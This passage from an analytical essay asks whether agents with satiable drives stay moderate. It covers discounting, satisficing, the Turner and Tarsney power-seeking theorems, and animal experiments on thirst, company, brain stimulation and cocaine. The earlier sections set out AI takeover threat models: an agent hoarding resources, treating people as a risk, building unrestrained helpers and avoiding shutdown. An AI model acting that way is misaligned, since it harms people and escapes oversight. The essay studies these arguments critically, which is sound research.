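With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ the sum is about 1,244, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ it is about 0.5. The first sum is larger partly because the patient agent counts more days. Homeostatic reward multiplies later drives by $1-\gamma$, so in units of reward the expected losses are about 12.6 and 0.5. A fairer comparison is how much hunger each agent would accept now to remove the risk completely. The patient agent would accept 68 days at a drive of 25, while the impatient one would accept a single day about 0.7 units short of food.

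An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per day isn't especially patient either. It gives a day one year from now about 2.6% of the weight it gives today, and many people plan much more than a year ahead.

A satiated agent that looks ahead still has strong reason to secure its supplies. Its set point regulates the food in its body but doesn't limit how much it stores. Oxygen may be a misleading example for this reason. Because air is free and reliable, most people don't hoard oxygen, but divers, who can't count on free or reliable air, carry a reserve.

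The agent has less reason to secure supplies as it becomes safer. Cutting the daily risk from 1% to 0.1% reduces the patient agent's discounted drive by about 1,018 points. The next tenfold cut reduces it by 201, and the one after that by 22. If making each cut also adds 100 points, the agent makes only the first two.

The calculation also does not determine how the agent reduces the risk. The agent might make an agreement with a second supplier or seize all the farmland in the region. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI to treat people as one of the risks, because people could build a rival AI. They also point out that an AI that can be satisfied might still need a whole solar system to satisfy it, much like a homeostatic agent that starts 1,000 units below its set point.

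### Effort, overshoot and conflicting values

These arguments rely on very small gains, so they can fail if the effort of acquiring more is even slightly larger than those gains. If each unit of either good takes the agent 0.002 in effort, it gathers 6.2 units of $x$ and no $y$, even if a million units are available. Its preference for $y$ is still open-ended but doesn't affect what it does. In practice, acquiring more also tends to get harder, since the agent takes the easiest resources first and neighbours begin to object.

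In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies have little commercial reason to build systems that avoid work, and that an agent that dislikes effort may find it easy to build another that doesn't. The two-goods example supports the second argument. If the agent works alone, with a deduction of 0.002 points per unit, it ends up with about 0.986 points. If it can build a helper that gathers everything for a single deduction of 0.05, it ends up with 1.042, so it builds the helper.

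Disliking effort reliably restrains an agent only if the agent also dislikes using other people's or systems' effort and resources. People who delegate usually have to pay helpers who have limits too, so laziness may restrain people better than it would restrain software.

Another possible restraint is to penalize overshoot, as the peaked score for cans does. If the agent with two goods lost 0.01 points for every unit it owned beyond 20, it would stop at 20 however easy the rest were to get. But the penalty has to apply to whatever the agent might accumulate. To discourage a full larder, it must count the cans in the larder, not just the food in the body. Even then, an agent scored on having exactly 20 cans might keep recounting them.

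In people, other values can have the same effect as such a penalty. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money helps with many goals, but that someone who could get away with robbing a bank may still refuse out of concern for other people, fairness and the law. Yudkowsky and Soares treat each additional preference as another chance for an agent to be insatiable. Thorstad's example shows that an additional preference about how the agent gets what it wants can also limit what it does to satisfy the others.

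With the same two goods and 100 units, most of the obvious alternatives to adding the agent's wants together don't restore moderation.

| How the agent combines $1-e^{-x}$ and $0.001y$ | Units of x | Units of y | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them | 6.9 | 93.1 | 0 |
| Multiplies them | 4.6 | 95.4 | 0 |
| Raises whichever is lower | 0.1 | 99.9 | 0 |
| Stops once they reach 0.9 and 0.05 | 2.3 | 50 | 47.7 |

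Attending to the most urgent need kept the can-collecting robot from running out of power, but here it produces the most lopsided result. The want for $y$ is so hard to satisfy that it stays the most urgent until almost all the resources are used. Only the rule with thresholds leaves any resources unused.

### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon proposed that people actually choose by using thresholds, an approach he later called satisficing. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he describes a man selling a house who regards any offer above $15,000 as satisfactory. An offer of $25,000 is better than one of $16,000, but Simon argues that offers often come one at a time, so the seller may never have to choose between the two. When a choice has several aspects, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job, each can have its own threshold, so the person doesn't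 need to decide how much salary is worth a degree of warmth.

Simon explains settling for a good enough option by limited knowledge and computing power, and says little about limited desire. In his example, a seller would like more money but can't calculate the chance of a better offer. In chess, he estimated that looking for a clearly good move, instead of the best one, reduced the possible lines of play to examine from about $10^{24}$ to fewer than 100. If people settle for this reason, an agent that could calculate more easily would have less reason to settle.

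Simon suggests that a person's threshold for what is satisfactory rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. An agent that worked this way would keep raising its standards as it became more capable.

The case for moderation is stronger if real agents don't make overall plans for their resources. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Simon describes an organism that deals with its needs one at a time, in a queue. A drive starts an activity, such as looking for food. The activity ends when the organism reaches its goal, does well enough, runs out of patience or has tried everything it knows. If another drive becomes urgent, it interrupts the activity.

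An organism like this never works out the best use of everything within reach, so it might never act on a want as weak as the one for $y$. It still needs some foresight, because, as Simon notes, hunger has to begin early enough for the animal to find food before its body's stores run out. But evolution can build this foresight into the timing of hunger, so the animal doesn't have to calculate its risk of starving decades from now.

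In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) argues that satisficing would be unstable in an agent that can rewrite itself. Armstrong's satisficer only needs its expected utility to reach a target. A maximizer with the same goal would do at least as well on average, so if the satisficer can easily become one, doing so is an easy way to reach its target.

One commenter on Armstrong's post gives an example of a satisficer who can meet her target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally has a target of 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she turns down the 9. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, which gives her an average of 8.5. If she became a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for the 10 and average 9.

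This shows that a satisficer will sometimes need to become a maximizer and often has no objection to doing so, but not that satisficers in general prefer to. A satisficer that can already reach its target is indifferent to changing, so whether it does depends on how it breaks ties. The bounded can robot was similarly indifferent between 20 cans and 40.

Much also depends on whether the limit applies to the average result or to the number of paperclips the agent values. Armstrong's satisficer has a target for its average result, so a one-in-$10^{100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips would satisfy it, because the average is 10. An agent that stopped valuing additional paperclips after the ninth would much prefer nine for certain. Another commenter describes an agent that values only results between 8 and 11 paperclips. This agent has a positive reason not to become an ordinary paperclip maximizer,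 which would make more than 11.

Armstrong answers that an agent with a limit built into its utility function is already a maximizer, just of a different function. That is true, so knowing whether an agent is a maximizer does little to help us predict how much it will acquire. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a related approach, in which an agent aims for a target expected value instead of the highest possible one.

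### What the power-seeking theorems prove

A group of mathematical results supports a more general claim, that most goals give an agent reason to stay active and keep its options open. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work with Markov decision processes, the formal version of the can robot's world of states, actions and rewards. They define the power of a state $s$ as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

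$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V_R^*$ is the highest return available from the state. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change the state it is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

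In these theorems, "most goals" means most ways of assigning a given set of values to the possible outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. We can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, cherry and apple in six ways. Death has the highest value in two of them, and one of the fruits does in the other four. Staying alive is therefore best in most cases, because it leads to more outcomes.

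Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the environment, a similar majority exists whenever one choice offers a copy of every option that another offers. They conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. These results assume a finite number of states, a fully observable world and an agent that behaves optimally. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with a discount factor near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

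Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that agents behave optimally. They require only that changing an agent's settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. Their result covers agents that satisfice and agents that choose at random, but not an agent that always does the same thing.

These theorems can therefore still apply to a satiated agent, but they imply little about how much it will acquire. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent that gets reward in only one state goes to that state and stays there. It has reason to avoid shutdown, but no reason to collect more options once it arrives. For an agent that has all the food it needs, the theorems support the argument about defence much more than the argument about open-ended wants.

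Thorstad doubts that the counting tells us much about any actual agent, because an agent pursues its own goals, not rearrangements of them. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. But a sensible agent might see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states is also a poor guide to whether an agent will resist shutdown.

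This objection seems right, though limited. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements of reward are more likely than others, and that AI designers try to choose good ones. Biological drives are not random either. Most rearrangements of hunger would reward an animal for something other than being fed, and evolution would have removed them.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited version of the claim. The model allows any ranking of a finite set of outcomes, not just goals that are discounted sums of rewards. Every agent in the model has bounded utility, so a ceiling on utility is not enough to make power useless. Tarsney finds that power does help with most goals in a certain sense, but that we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The result is therefore most predictive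 for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Very few people ever have that chance, so the moderation of ordinary people is weak evidence about what a satiable agent would do if it had one.

We have to observe people to learn whether their wants are open-ended and what limits those wants. The agent with six units of resources and the agent deterred by effort both look as though they want only $x$. To distinguish them from an agent that has enough, we would have to watch how they behave when resources become plentiful and easy to get. People whose wants satiate should stop acquiring more. If people keep acquiring, something else must have been holding them back before, such as the effort required, other people's resistance or a lack of opportunity.

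## Laboratory evidence that drives satiate and compete

Laboratory animals can get plentiful resources with almost no effort. If a thirsty bird can get water with one peck at a key and still eventually stops pecking, neither scarcity nor effort is a good explanation for why it stops.

### Thirst and salt

In the 1969 water experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, thirsty birds first learned to peck a green key for water by mouth. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and added a yellow one. In one group, the yellow key delivered water by mouth. In the other, it sent the same amount directly into the stomach through a tube. Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The birds that could drink switched to the yellow key, pecking it more and more at first and then less. The birds with stomach tubes never took an interest in it.

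The birds abandoned the green key because it no longer brought water. The yellow key never stopped working, so the birds that stopped pecking it had presumably had enough water. Birds that got part of their water by tube stopped after the same total amount of water as the others. Keramati and Gutkin predict that a bird receiving half its water by tube will peck more slowly and take longer to stop, because each peck seems to bring less, but the experiment did not test this.

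Water in the stomach affects what animals learn about drinks, although it doesn't reward pecking. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) recorded midbrain dopamine neurons, which help animals learn what leads to reward, in mice that had gone without water overnight. During a five-minute drink, 22% of the neurons became active in time with licking. A second wave of activity started in 39% of the neurons about ten minutes after the mice began drinking, when the bottle was gone, at about the time water reaches the blood. A salty drink that ultimately dehydrates mice produced the first wave but not the second. Water infused into the stomach produced the delayed activity without drinking, and the response was smaller in mice that were not thirsty.

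Grove and colleagues gave mice two flavoured drinks. Each lick of one triggered an infusion of an equal volume of water into the stomach, and each lick of the other triggered an infusion of saline. After three days of training, the mice strongly preferred the flavour paired with water, even in a test without infusions. In a version where the mice drank for only ten minutes, silencing their dopamine neurons after the drinks were gone prevented them from learning the preference.

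This suggests that later changes in the blood could keep the taste-based estimate in Keramati and Gutkin's model accurate by correcting it. But the brain can also get the wrong signal. When Grove and colleagues stimulated thirst neurons in mice that had already drunk enough water, the mice drank voraciously.

The water experiments show that an animal loses interest in water, but not whether drinking more becomes unpleasant. Salt provides better evidence for a reward that peaks and then falls. Rodents with normal sodium levels avoid strong salt solutions, while rodents short of sodium drink them eagerly. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) explain in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* that dopamine responses to the taste of salt also depend on the animal's sodium balance. However, strong salt solutions also dehydrate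 animals, so rodents may be avoiding dehydration as well as excess sodium.

Rats short of sodium like lithium chloride as much as sodium, because it activates the same taste fibres, but they take only about a tenth of their intake from a potassium solution when sodium is available. Duriez and colleagues reproduced these preferences with a homeostatic reinforcement learning model. They tuned the model to match the potassium result, so that match is not independent support. The same simulated rats also reproduced the dopamine responses, which is more impressive.

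### Warmth

The ethanol experiment is better evidence that the body defends a temperature than that animals stop seeking warmth once they have enough. The experimenters measured the rats' temperature every half hour for two hours after each injection. Once the rats had learned to counteract the cooling, the experimenters gave the warning signal without ethanol for four sessions, which weakened the learned response. When they gave ethanol again, the rats cooled more than they had just before those sessions.

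The rats were therefore defending their temperature with a prediction they could learn and unlearn, but they had no choice to make. An experiment on satiation would have to let cold animals work for heat and record when they stop, as the water experiment did for thirst.

### Company

*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* describes similar experiments on the need for company. The researchers separated adult female mice of six strains from their siblings for up to five days, then measured how much they interacted in a ten-minute reunion. They used females because isolated males tend to fight or mate. Mice of every strain sought more contact after isolation, though the increase was much larger in some strains than in others. The effect grew with time spent alone but levelled off after five days, and one hour together satisfied the need that had built up.

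The researchers found isolation neurons in the hypothalamus, which are active when a mouse is alone, and reunion neurons, which become active when it has company. Many reunion neurons connect directly to the isolation neurons and probably inhibit them. Stimulating the isolation neurons made mice that already had company seek more of it, while stimulating the reunion neurons made isolated mice seek less. Mice also avoided a chamber where their isolation neurons were stimulated and preferred one where their reunion neurons were stimulated.

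This fits Hull's view of drive as unpleasant better than the brain-stimulation experiments in Berridge's review do, since rats in those experiments worked for a current that made them eat. But the unpleasantness may be separate from the motivation. When the researchers stimulated only the isolation neurons' connections to the habenula, a region that processes negative emotions, mice avoided the chamber but did not become more sociable. Inhibiting the reunion neurons did not make isolated mice seek more contact. Either the researchers inhibited too few of these neurons, or something else contributes to satiation.

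Touch seems to be an important part of what satisfies the mice. After three days behind a perforated divider, mice that could hear and smell their siblings sought as much contact as mice that had been completely alone. Isolated mice sought less contact after running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, but not after running through a bare tunnel. Soft cloth can therefore partly satisfy a drive that presumably evolved to keep mice in groups.

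Tomova (2020) compared isolation with fasting in 40 adults. Each spent ten hours alone, without email, social media or fiction, and on another day went ten hours without food. In the evening, they lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities, and flowers. Thirty-six felt lonelier after isolation than before. On a 100-point scale, craving for company averaged 66 after isolation, and craving for food averaged 80 after fasting.

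In a midbrain region rich in dopamine neurons, food pictures produced more brain activity after fasting than after isolation, but social pictures did not produce significantly more after isolation than after fasting. Both differences were significant when Tomova looked instead at the parts of the midbrain that responded most to reward and novelty. Compared with an ordinary day, neither fasting nor isolation significantly increased the response to what people were missing, and isolation reduced the response to food. But the study did not control what people ate on the ordinary day, so they may just have been hungrier then.

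All participants were still deprived when they entered the scanner, so the study is evidence that a need for company builds up, but not that company satisfies it. This need also seems to build more slowly than hunger. In the eight-hour experiment by Stijovic and colleagues, hunger ratings rose about 9.4 points an hour faster without food than on a baseline day, while the desire for company rose about 2.3 points an hour faster in isolation. Fasting did not make people lonelier, and isolation did not make them hungrier.

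The need for company probably doesn't have a set point like the one for body temperature. The body resists becoming either too hot or too cold, but these experiments only tested too little company, not whether mice withdraw when they have more than usual. Mice also make up for five days alone in only an hour. The size of the shortage would matter more if contact refilled a store, so the need seems to work more like an alarm that contact switches off.

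Long isolation seems to change the response to being alone. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, a review of animal research, reports that the behavioural effects of isolation stay similar from one hour to one week, while the effects of chronic isolation appear after about two weeks and then get worse. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* describes a similar change in people, who crave company after brief isolation but show weaker activity in motivational regions of the brain with chronic loneliness. People in Tomova's study who were lonelier to begin with also craved company less after ten hours alone. The target level of social contact may move towards what a person is used to, or chronic loneliness may impair the system that detects a shortage of it.

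The US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health notes in *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain’s Craving Responses to Social Isolation* that researchers still need to find out how much social contact, and what kind, is enough. So there is good evidence in mice that social contact satiates, but not that mice or people act to maintain a fixed amount of it.

### Hunger against danger, parenting and helping

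Competition between drives could limit how far an animal pursues any one drive, even before that drive is satisfied. In the homeostatic model, growing thirst makes food less rewarding. Real animals respond more selectively, and how much one drive suppresses another depends on the situation.

Mice look for food less when a predator is near, but the more calories they need, the more danger they tolerate. Part of this happens inside the hunger system. Cells that respond to predators reduce the activity of AgRP neurons, which are in the hypothalamus and promote hunger. Miralpeix, Eraso‐Pichot and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic POMC Neurons Gate the Fear‐Feeding Trade‐Off*, taught fasted mice to expect danger and found that activating POMC neurons, which suppress appetite, also reduced how much the mice ate during the threat.

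Hunger can also suppress responses to injury. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter describes experiments in which hungry mice spent less time than other mice licking an inflamed paw, but reacted just as much to heat or pressure. Responding less to an existing injury is useful if it takes months to heal, because the animal still has to leave its nest to find food, but ignoring a new source of pain would be more dangerous.

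Food-deprived nursing mothers still choose their pups over food when a test offers both, although hunger shortens and disrupts their care. Neuroscience News' *Hungry Brain Rewrites Emotional Priorities* reports that hunger makes some non-nursing female mice aggressive towards pups, depending on the stage of their hormonal cycle. AgRP neurons cause this too, by suppressing a brain region that supports parenting.

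In *Negative energy balance hinders prosocial helping behavior*, Pozo, Milà-Guascha and colleagues (2023) put a free mouse next to a cagemate trapped in a restrainer. About 42% of mice with unlimited food helped the trapped mouse get out. Food restriction, type 2 diabetes and directly activating AgRP neurons all made mice less helpful. Activating the neurons was enough, so the effect doesn't require a shortage of energy.

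It is less clear whether the mice meant to help. Ueno, Suemitsu and colleagues (2019), in *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint Tool*, attribute similar behaviour to interest in the tube. *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats* describes the same dispute about rats. In one experiment, 17 of 23 rats learned to free a trapped companion, and later studies repeatedly confirmed the behaviour without settling its motive. Pozo and colleagues found that helping did not depend on getting to spend time with the freed mouse, which rules out one selfish explanation but not curiosity. If the mice were only curious, hunger was still competing with another motive, but the experiment would be little evidence of concern for others.

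Studies also conflict on how isolation affects appetite. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* reports that isolated mice lost weight, and that stimulating a pathway from the isolation neurons to an appetite-controlling region made mice eat less. But in *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation*, mice ate more during a short isolation, and those that ate the most showed the strongest preference for company afterwards. Stijovic and colleagues also found no change in people's hunger, so it is too early to say that loneliness generally suppresses appetite.

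Competition between drives can moderate an animal's behavior, as when it stops a hungry mouse from taking a fatal risk, but it can also make the mouse neglect pups or an injury in order to eat. An urgent drive can crowd out the others indefinitely unless it subsides once the animal gets what it needs.

### A common currency or separate circuits

According to the standard view in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, an animal's brain chooses between food and water by giving each a value on a single scale, or common currency, and picking the one with the higher value. Keramati and Gutkin's model works this way, since it combines all the drives into one number. Hayden and Niv argued against the standard view in 2021, proposing that brains may not compute such values by default, because an animal could instead learn directly which action to take in each situation or follow simple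 rules.

It is hard to tell from an animal's choices whether it calculates values for its options. If an animal drinks when its water shortage is larger and eats when its food shortage is larger, we can assign values to food and water that predict every choice. But the animal could be following the rule "deal with the larger shortage" without calculating values.

Brain recordings provide some evidence for each side. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) found that overlapping groups of dopamine neurons respond to cues for food and cues for water. Stimulating AgRP neurons, which promote hunger, strengthened the responses to food cues beyond their level in natural hunger, but did not strengthen the responses to water cues. This is roughly what we would expect if each need adjusted the value of its own reward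 before the brain compared the rewards.

The overlap is smaller after an animal has swallowed something. Grove and colleagues found no correlation between individual dopamine neurons' responses to water in the stomach and their responses to nutrients there. In people, the midbrain's responses to food and company were partly similar, but the two cravings involved different parts of the striatum, a region that receives dopamine signals and helps select actions. According to *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*, social cues in Tomova's study activated the caudate, while food cues activated the nucleus accumbens.

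Neurons that respond to both food and water might only signal that something important is about to happen, rather than represent the value of both on one scale. For a stricter test, researchers could find amounts of food and water that an animal values equally, then check whether the same neurons respond equally to both. If the animal became hungrier and would give up the food only for twice as much water, the responses of neurons that use one scale should change to match.

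An animal could satiate whether it uses a single scale or separate systems for food and water. The homeostatic agent uses a single scale and still stops eating, while an animal with separate systems could overeat if its feeding system never shut off.

Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, think separate systems are an important protection. They treat each drive as a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for evolutionary fitness. Eating usually helps an animal survive and reproduce, but an animal that only ate would not survive or reproduce for long. The hypothalamus has separate circuits for goals such as feeding, drinking and mating, and they describe the striatum as a "parliament" that decides between competing goals. They think balancing these goals serves fitness better than pursuing one excessively, and that addiction and rumination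 occur when the system gets stuck on a single goal.

The paper is a commentary and doesn't test this claim. The experiments on hunger suggest that separate circuits are not enough, because artificially activating AgRP neurons can suppress helping even in an animal that has plenty of food. Normally, nutrients in the stomach inhibit these neurons, so hunger loses its influence after a meal. The reunion neurons seem to curb the drive for company in a similar way. A drive that nothing inhibited could keep dominating the others, however many there were.

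The circuits can also suppress each other directly, before any final decision between goals. AgRP neurons can suppress the parenting system, and predator-sensitive cells can suppress AgRP neurons. These connections may help keep the drives in balance, but they also allow a fault in one circuit to spread to others.

### Short experiments and long-term restraint

The best evidence for satiation concerns single bouts of behaviour lasting minutes or hours. A bird drinks until it has had enough, and a mouse that has been alone for days loses its extra interest in company within an hour of rejoining other mice. Healthy people with ordinary food, water and company probably satiate in the same way, since they share similar needs and many brain structures with these animals.

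It is harder to infer what the animals would do if they could accumulate things. The birds in the water experiment could drink but could not store water for later. An agent with no current need may still want to protect its future supply, and an experiment that offers only immediate consumption cannot detect this. Researchers could let animals that are not thirsty work to fill a tank for later, and vary how reliable their daily water supply is. If the animals filled the tank only when the supply was unreliable, that would suggest they store water for security rather than because they always want more.

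Volunteers in isolation studies have little reason to secure anything either. Tomova notes that, for ethical reasons, they must be able to predict when the isolation will end. Someone who knows she can see her friends at seven o'clock doesn't need to make new ones, move in with somebody or gain influence over other people. She might do any of these if she expected to be alone for years.

Short experiments can also miss small errors. An animal that eats 1% more than it needs at every meal will appear to satiate normally in each session, but the excess can add up over months or years. Short experiments can miss a weakening drive too, since someone may become less interested in company after a long period of loneliness. To find out whether satiation keeps a person moderate over a lifetime, researchers need to follow people for much longer, in places where they can store, spend and compete for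 what they want.

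## Cases in which satiation fails

If satiation restrains a drive, behaviour should become extreme when satiation fails and moderate again when it is restored. The first prediction can be tested in rats that stimulate their own brains or inject themselves with cocaine, and both can be tested in people treated for a missing appetite hormone.

### Brain stimulation

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes rats that could press a pedal to send up to half a second of current through an electrode in their own brain. When the pedal did nothing, rats accustomed to the box pressed it about five times an hour or less. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, tolerating more painful shocks than rats that had gone a day without eating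 would tolerate for food.

Whether a rat satiated depended on where its electrode was. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, in the forebrain, pressed the pedal about 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. At some sites, hunger also affected how often rats pressed. One rat pressed three times as often when hungry, though only at one level of current. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that food deprivation often increased pressing at sites where the current also made rats eat. So the current probably acts on some of the same cells that make food rewarding. But the current puts no food in the stomach, so it doesn't trigger the signals that end a meal.

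Some rats pressed a lever for electrical brain stimulation when they badly needed food. *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965) was among the first papers to report this. In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) tested it with 16 rats that could get water for only half an hour a day. For four days, a lever on one wall gave water and a lever on the opposite wall gave brain stimulation. Eight rats pressed for water at less than half their usual rate and did not recover over the four days. When Rossi and Stutz later repeated the test with food, the same eight rats neglected that too.

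The current might have removed the rats' hunger and thirst. To check, Rossi and Stutz recorded when each rat had stimulated itself and later played back the same pattern while only the food or water lever worked. The rats pressed for food and water about as much as usual. So they had still been hungry and thirsty during the competition, but preferred the current.

All eight rats that neglected food had electrodes in or near one dense bundle of reward fibres, and none of the other eight had an electrode in that bundle. The rats that neglected food had also pressed faster for stimulation from the start, so either the electrode site or the strength of the reward could explain the neglect. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (McMurray, Conway and Roitman, 2017), rats given a choice between weaker stimulation and sugar pellets either preferred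 the sugar or had no preference.

A rat that wanted as much stimulation as possible over its lifetime would eat regularly, because starving would end the stimulation. It would look moderate even though its want never satiates. A rat that neglects food for stimulation must therefore be short-sighted as well as insatiable.

### A reward that need does not reduce

To explain why people and animals overeat very palatable food, Keramati and Gutkin add to the homeostatic reward a bonus, $T$, that does not depend on need:

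$$r = D(H) - D(H+K) + T$$

$T$ is zero for ordinary food. In the simulation, agents start 50 units below the set point. Those that eat ordinary food settle at the set point, while those that eat palatable food with the same nutritional content settle above it. Agents that can choose between the two foods prefer the palatable one and also settle above the set point.

When the drive is the squared distance from the set point, the bonus has exactly the same effect as moving the set point from $H^*$ to

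$$H^* + \frac{T}{2K}$$

The agent that starts 5 units short receives rewards of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 for its first five units of food. A bonus of 4 per unit raises these to 13, 11, 9, 7 and 5, and the sixth and seventh units bring rewards of 3 and 1. The eighth would bring a reward of −1, so the agent stops after seven units, 2 above its set point. Keramati and Gutkin point out that one can also read the formula as an error in perception, because the agent acts as if its internal level were $T/2K$ lower than it is.

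The formula has $K$, the nutrition in each bite, in the denominator. If the bonus stays at 4 while the bites get less nutritious, the agent goes further and further past its set point:

| Nutrition per bite | Bites eaten | Final surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 250 | 20 |
| 0 | No limit | None, because the agent never fills up |

The last row describes the rat with the hypothalamic electrode fairly well. Each press is rewarding but doesn't change the rat's internal state, so the thousandth press is worth as much as the first.

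The simulated overeater settles because the penalty for each extra unit grows with the surplus, while the bonus stays the same. If the drive were the plain distance from the set point, every surplus unit would add a penalty of 1 and a bonus of 4, and the agent would never stop eating, even though it had a set point and the food was nourishing. The result also depends on what earns the bonus. If the bonus were proportional to nutrition, at 4 points per unit, the agent would stop 2 units above its set point whatever the size of the bites. Keramati and Gutkin chose the bonus term to represent overeating, so the simulation shows that a bonus that doesn't depend on need can produce a limited excess, but it isn't evidence that palatable food works this way.

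### Cocaine and a moving set point

In *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation*, Ahmed and Koob (1999) trained rats to inject themselves with cocaine, then gave one group access to the drug for one hour a day and the other group for six. The one-hour rats kept their intake low and steady, while the six-hour rats increased theirs until they were taking three times as much as the one-hour rats in the first hour of a session.

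Ahmed and Koob then varied the dose per injection, with the largest eight times the smallest. Rats in both groups took fewer injections when each was larger, so their total intake stayed roughly constant, but the six-hour rats took nearly twice as much at every dose. An animal that wanted as much cocaine as possible wouldn't cut back when the injections got stronger, so even the rats that had escalated were still satiating, but at a higher level.

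*Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) presents a model in which cocaine quickly raises an internal variable, probably related to dopamine activity in the striatum, towards its set point. This movement towards the set point is the reward. Each dose also raises the set point slightly, and time without the drug lowers it again. A simulated rat starts each session far below its set point, takes doses rapidly until it reaches it, and then takes just enough to stay there.

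In the simulations, the set point climbs from day to day only if the rat has more than three hours of access a day, because at three hours it rises during access by as much as it falls in the other 21. If both rates were constant, each hour of access would need seven hours of recovery. A rat with one hour of access a day would have 23 hours to recover, which is more than enough. A rat with six hours would need 42 hours and have only 18, so it would fall 24 hours further behind each day. At these rates, undoing the effect of 22 six-hour sessions would take about 33 days of one-hour access. Ahmed and Koob found that intake was still raised after two months, so actual recovery must be slower.

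Keramati and colleagues tested two less obvious predictions. The first is that a rat with a higher set point should start taking cocaine at a smaller dose and also reach a higher maximum rate of injections. Data from 17 rats showed this relationship. The second is that a rat should press several times in quick succession after a sudden cut in the dose. A rat that expects a large dose lets its level fall well below the set point before pressing, so it needs several small doses to catch up. In 21 rats, the first two gaps between injections after such a cut were shorter than later ones. Earlier models, in which a rat presses as soon as its level drops below the set point, do not predict this burst.

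Satiation also appears in relapse. Rats that had stopped pressing a lever because it no longer delivered cocaine started again after experimenters gave them a free dose. Pressing did not peak until five to ten minutes after the largest free dose. In the model, the dose takes the rat above its set point, so it has no reason to seek more until the excess clears.

The model's set point has an upper limit, which Keramati and colleagues justify by saying that biological variables cannot be infinite. This is a reasonable assumption for a rat, but the model's behaviour depends on it. Without the limit, long daily access would keep raising the set point. The agent would still satiate in every session, but it would take more cocaine each week than the week before.

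### Wanting without needing

Robinson and Berridge (1993), in *The neural basis of drug craving*, explain addiction without assuming a change in need. They distinguish liking, the pleasure a reward gives, from wanting (or incentive salience), the pull that a reward and its cues have on behaviour. They argue that repeated drug use makes the brain systems behind wanting oversensitive to the drug and its cues, but does not change the systems behind pleasure in the same way. A person can therefore crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more. *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* describes the same pattern, in which cues set off craving even when the person expects less pleasure.

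In the multiplicative version of incentive salience, an animal's current state scales a cue's learned value. Sensitization keeps the scaling factor for the drug high, so wanting the drug no longer depends on any shortage. This would explain why people can crave a drug long after they stop taking it. The moving set point explains this less well because it drifts back down during abstinence, so Keramati and colleagues have to explain late relapses partly by what the rat has learned about the lever.

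The evidence on escalation is mixed. *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*, a recent study of genetically diverse rats, found that the rats took more cocaine from the second short session onwards. This is evidence against a model in which short sessions cause no escalation, though some of the early increase may only be the rats learning what the lever does. The rats also came to take more in the first 15 minutes of a session, but both theories predict this, because an animal with a higher set point needs more of the drug at the start to reach it, and an animal that wants the drug more will take it more quickly.

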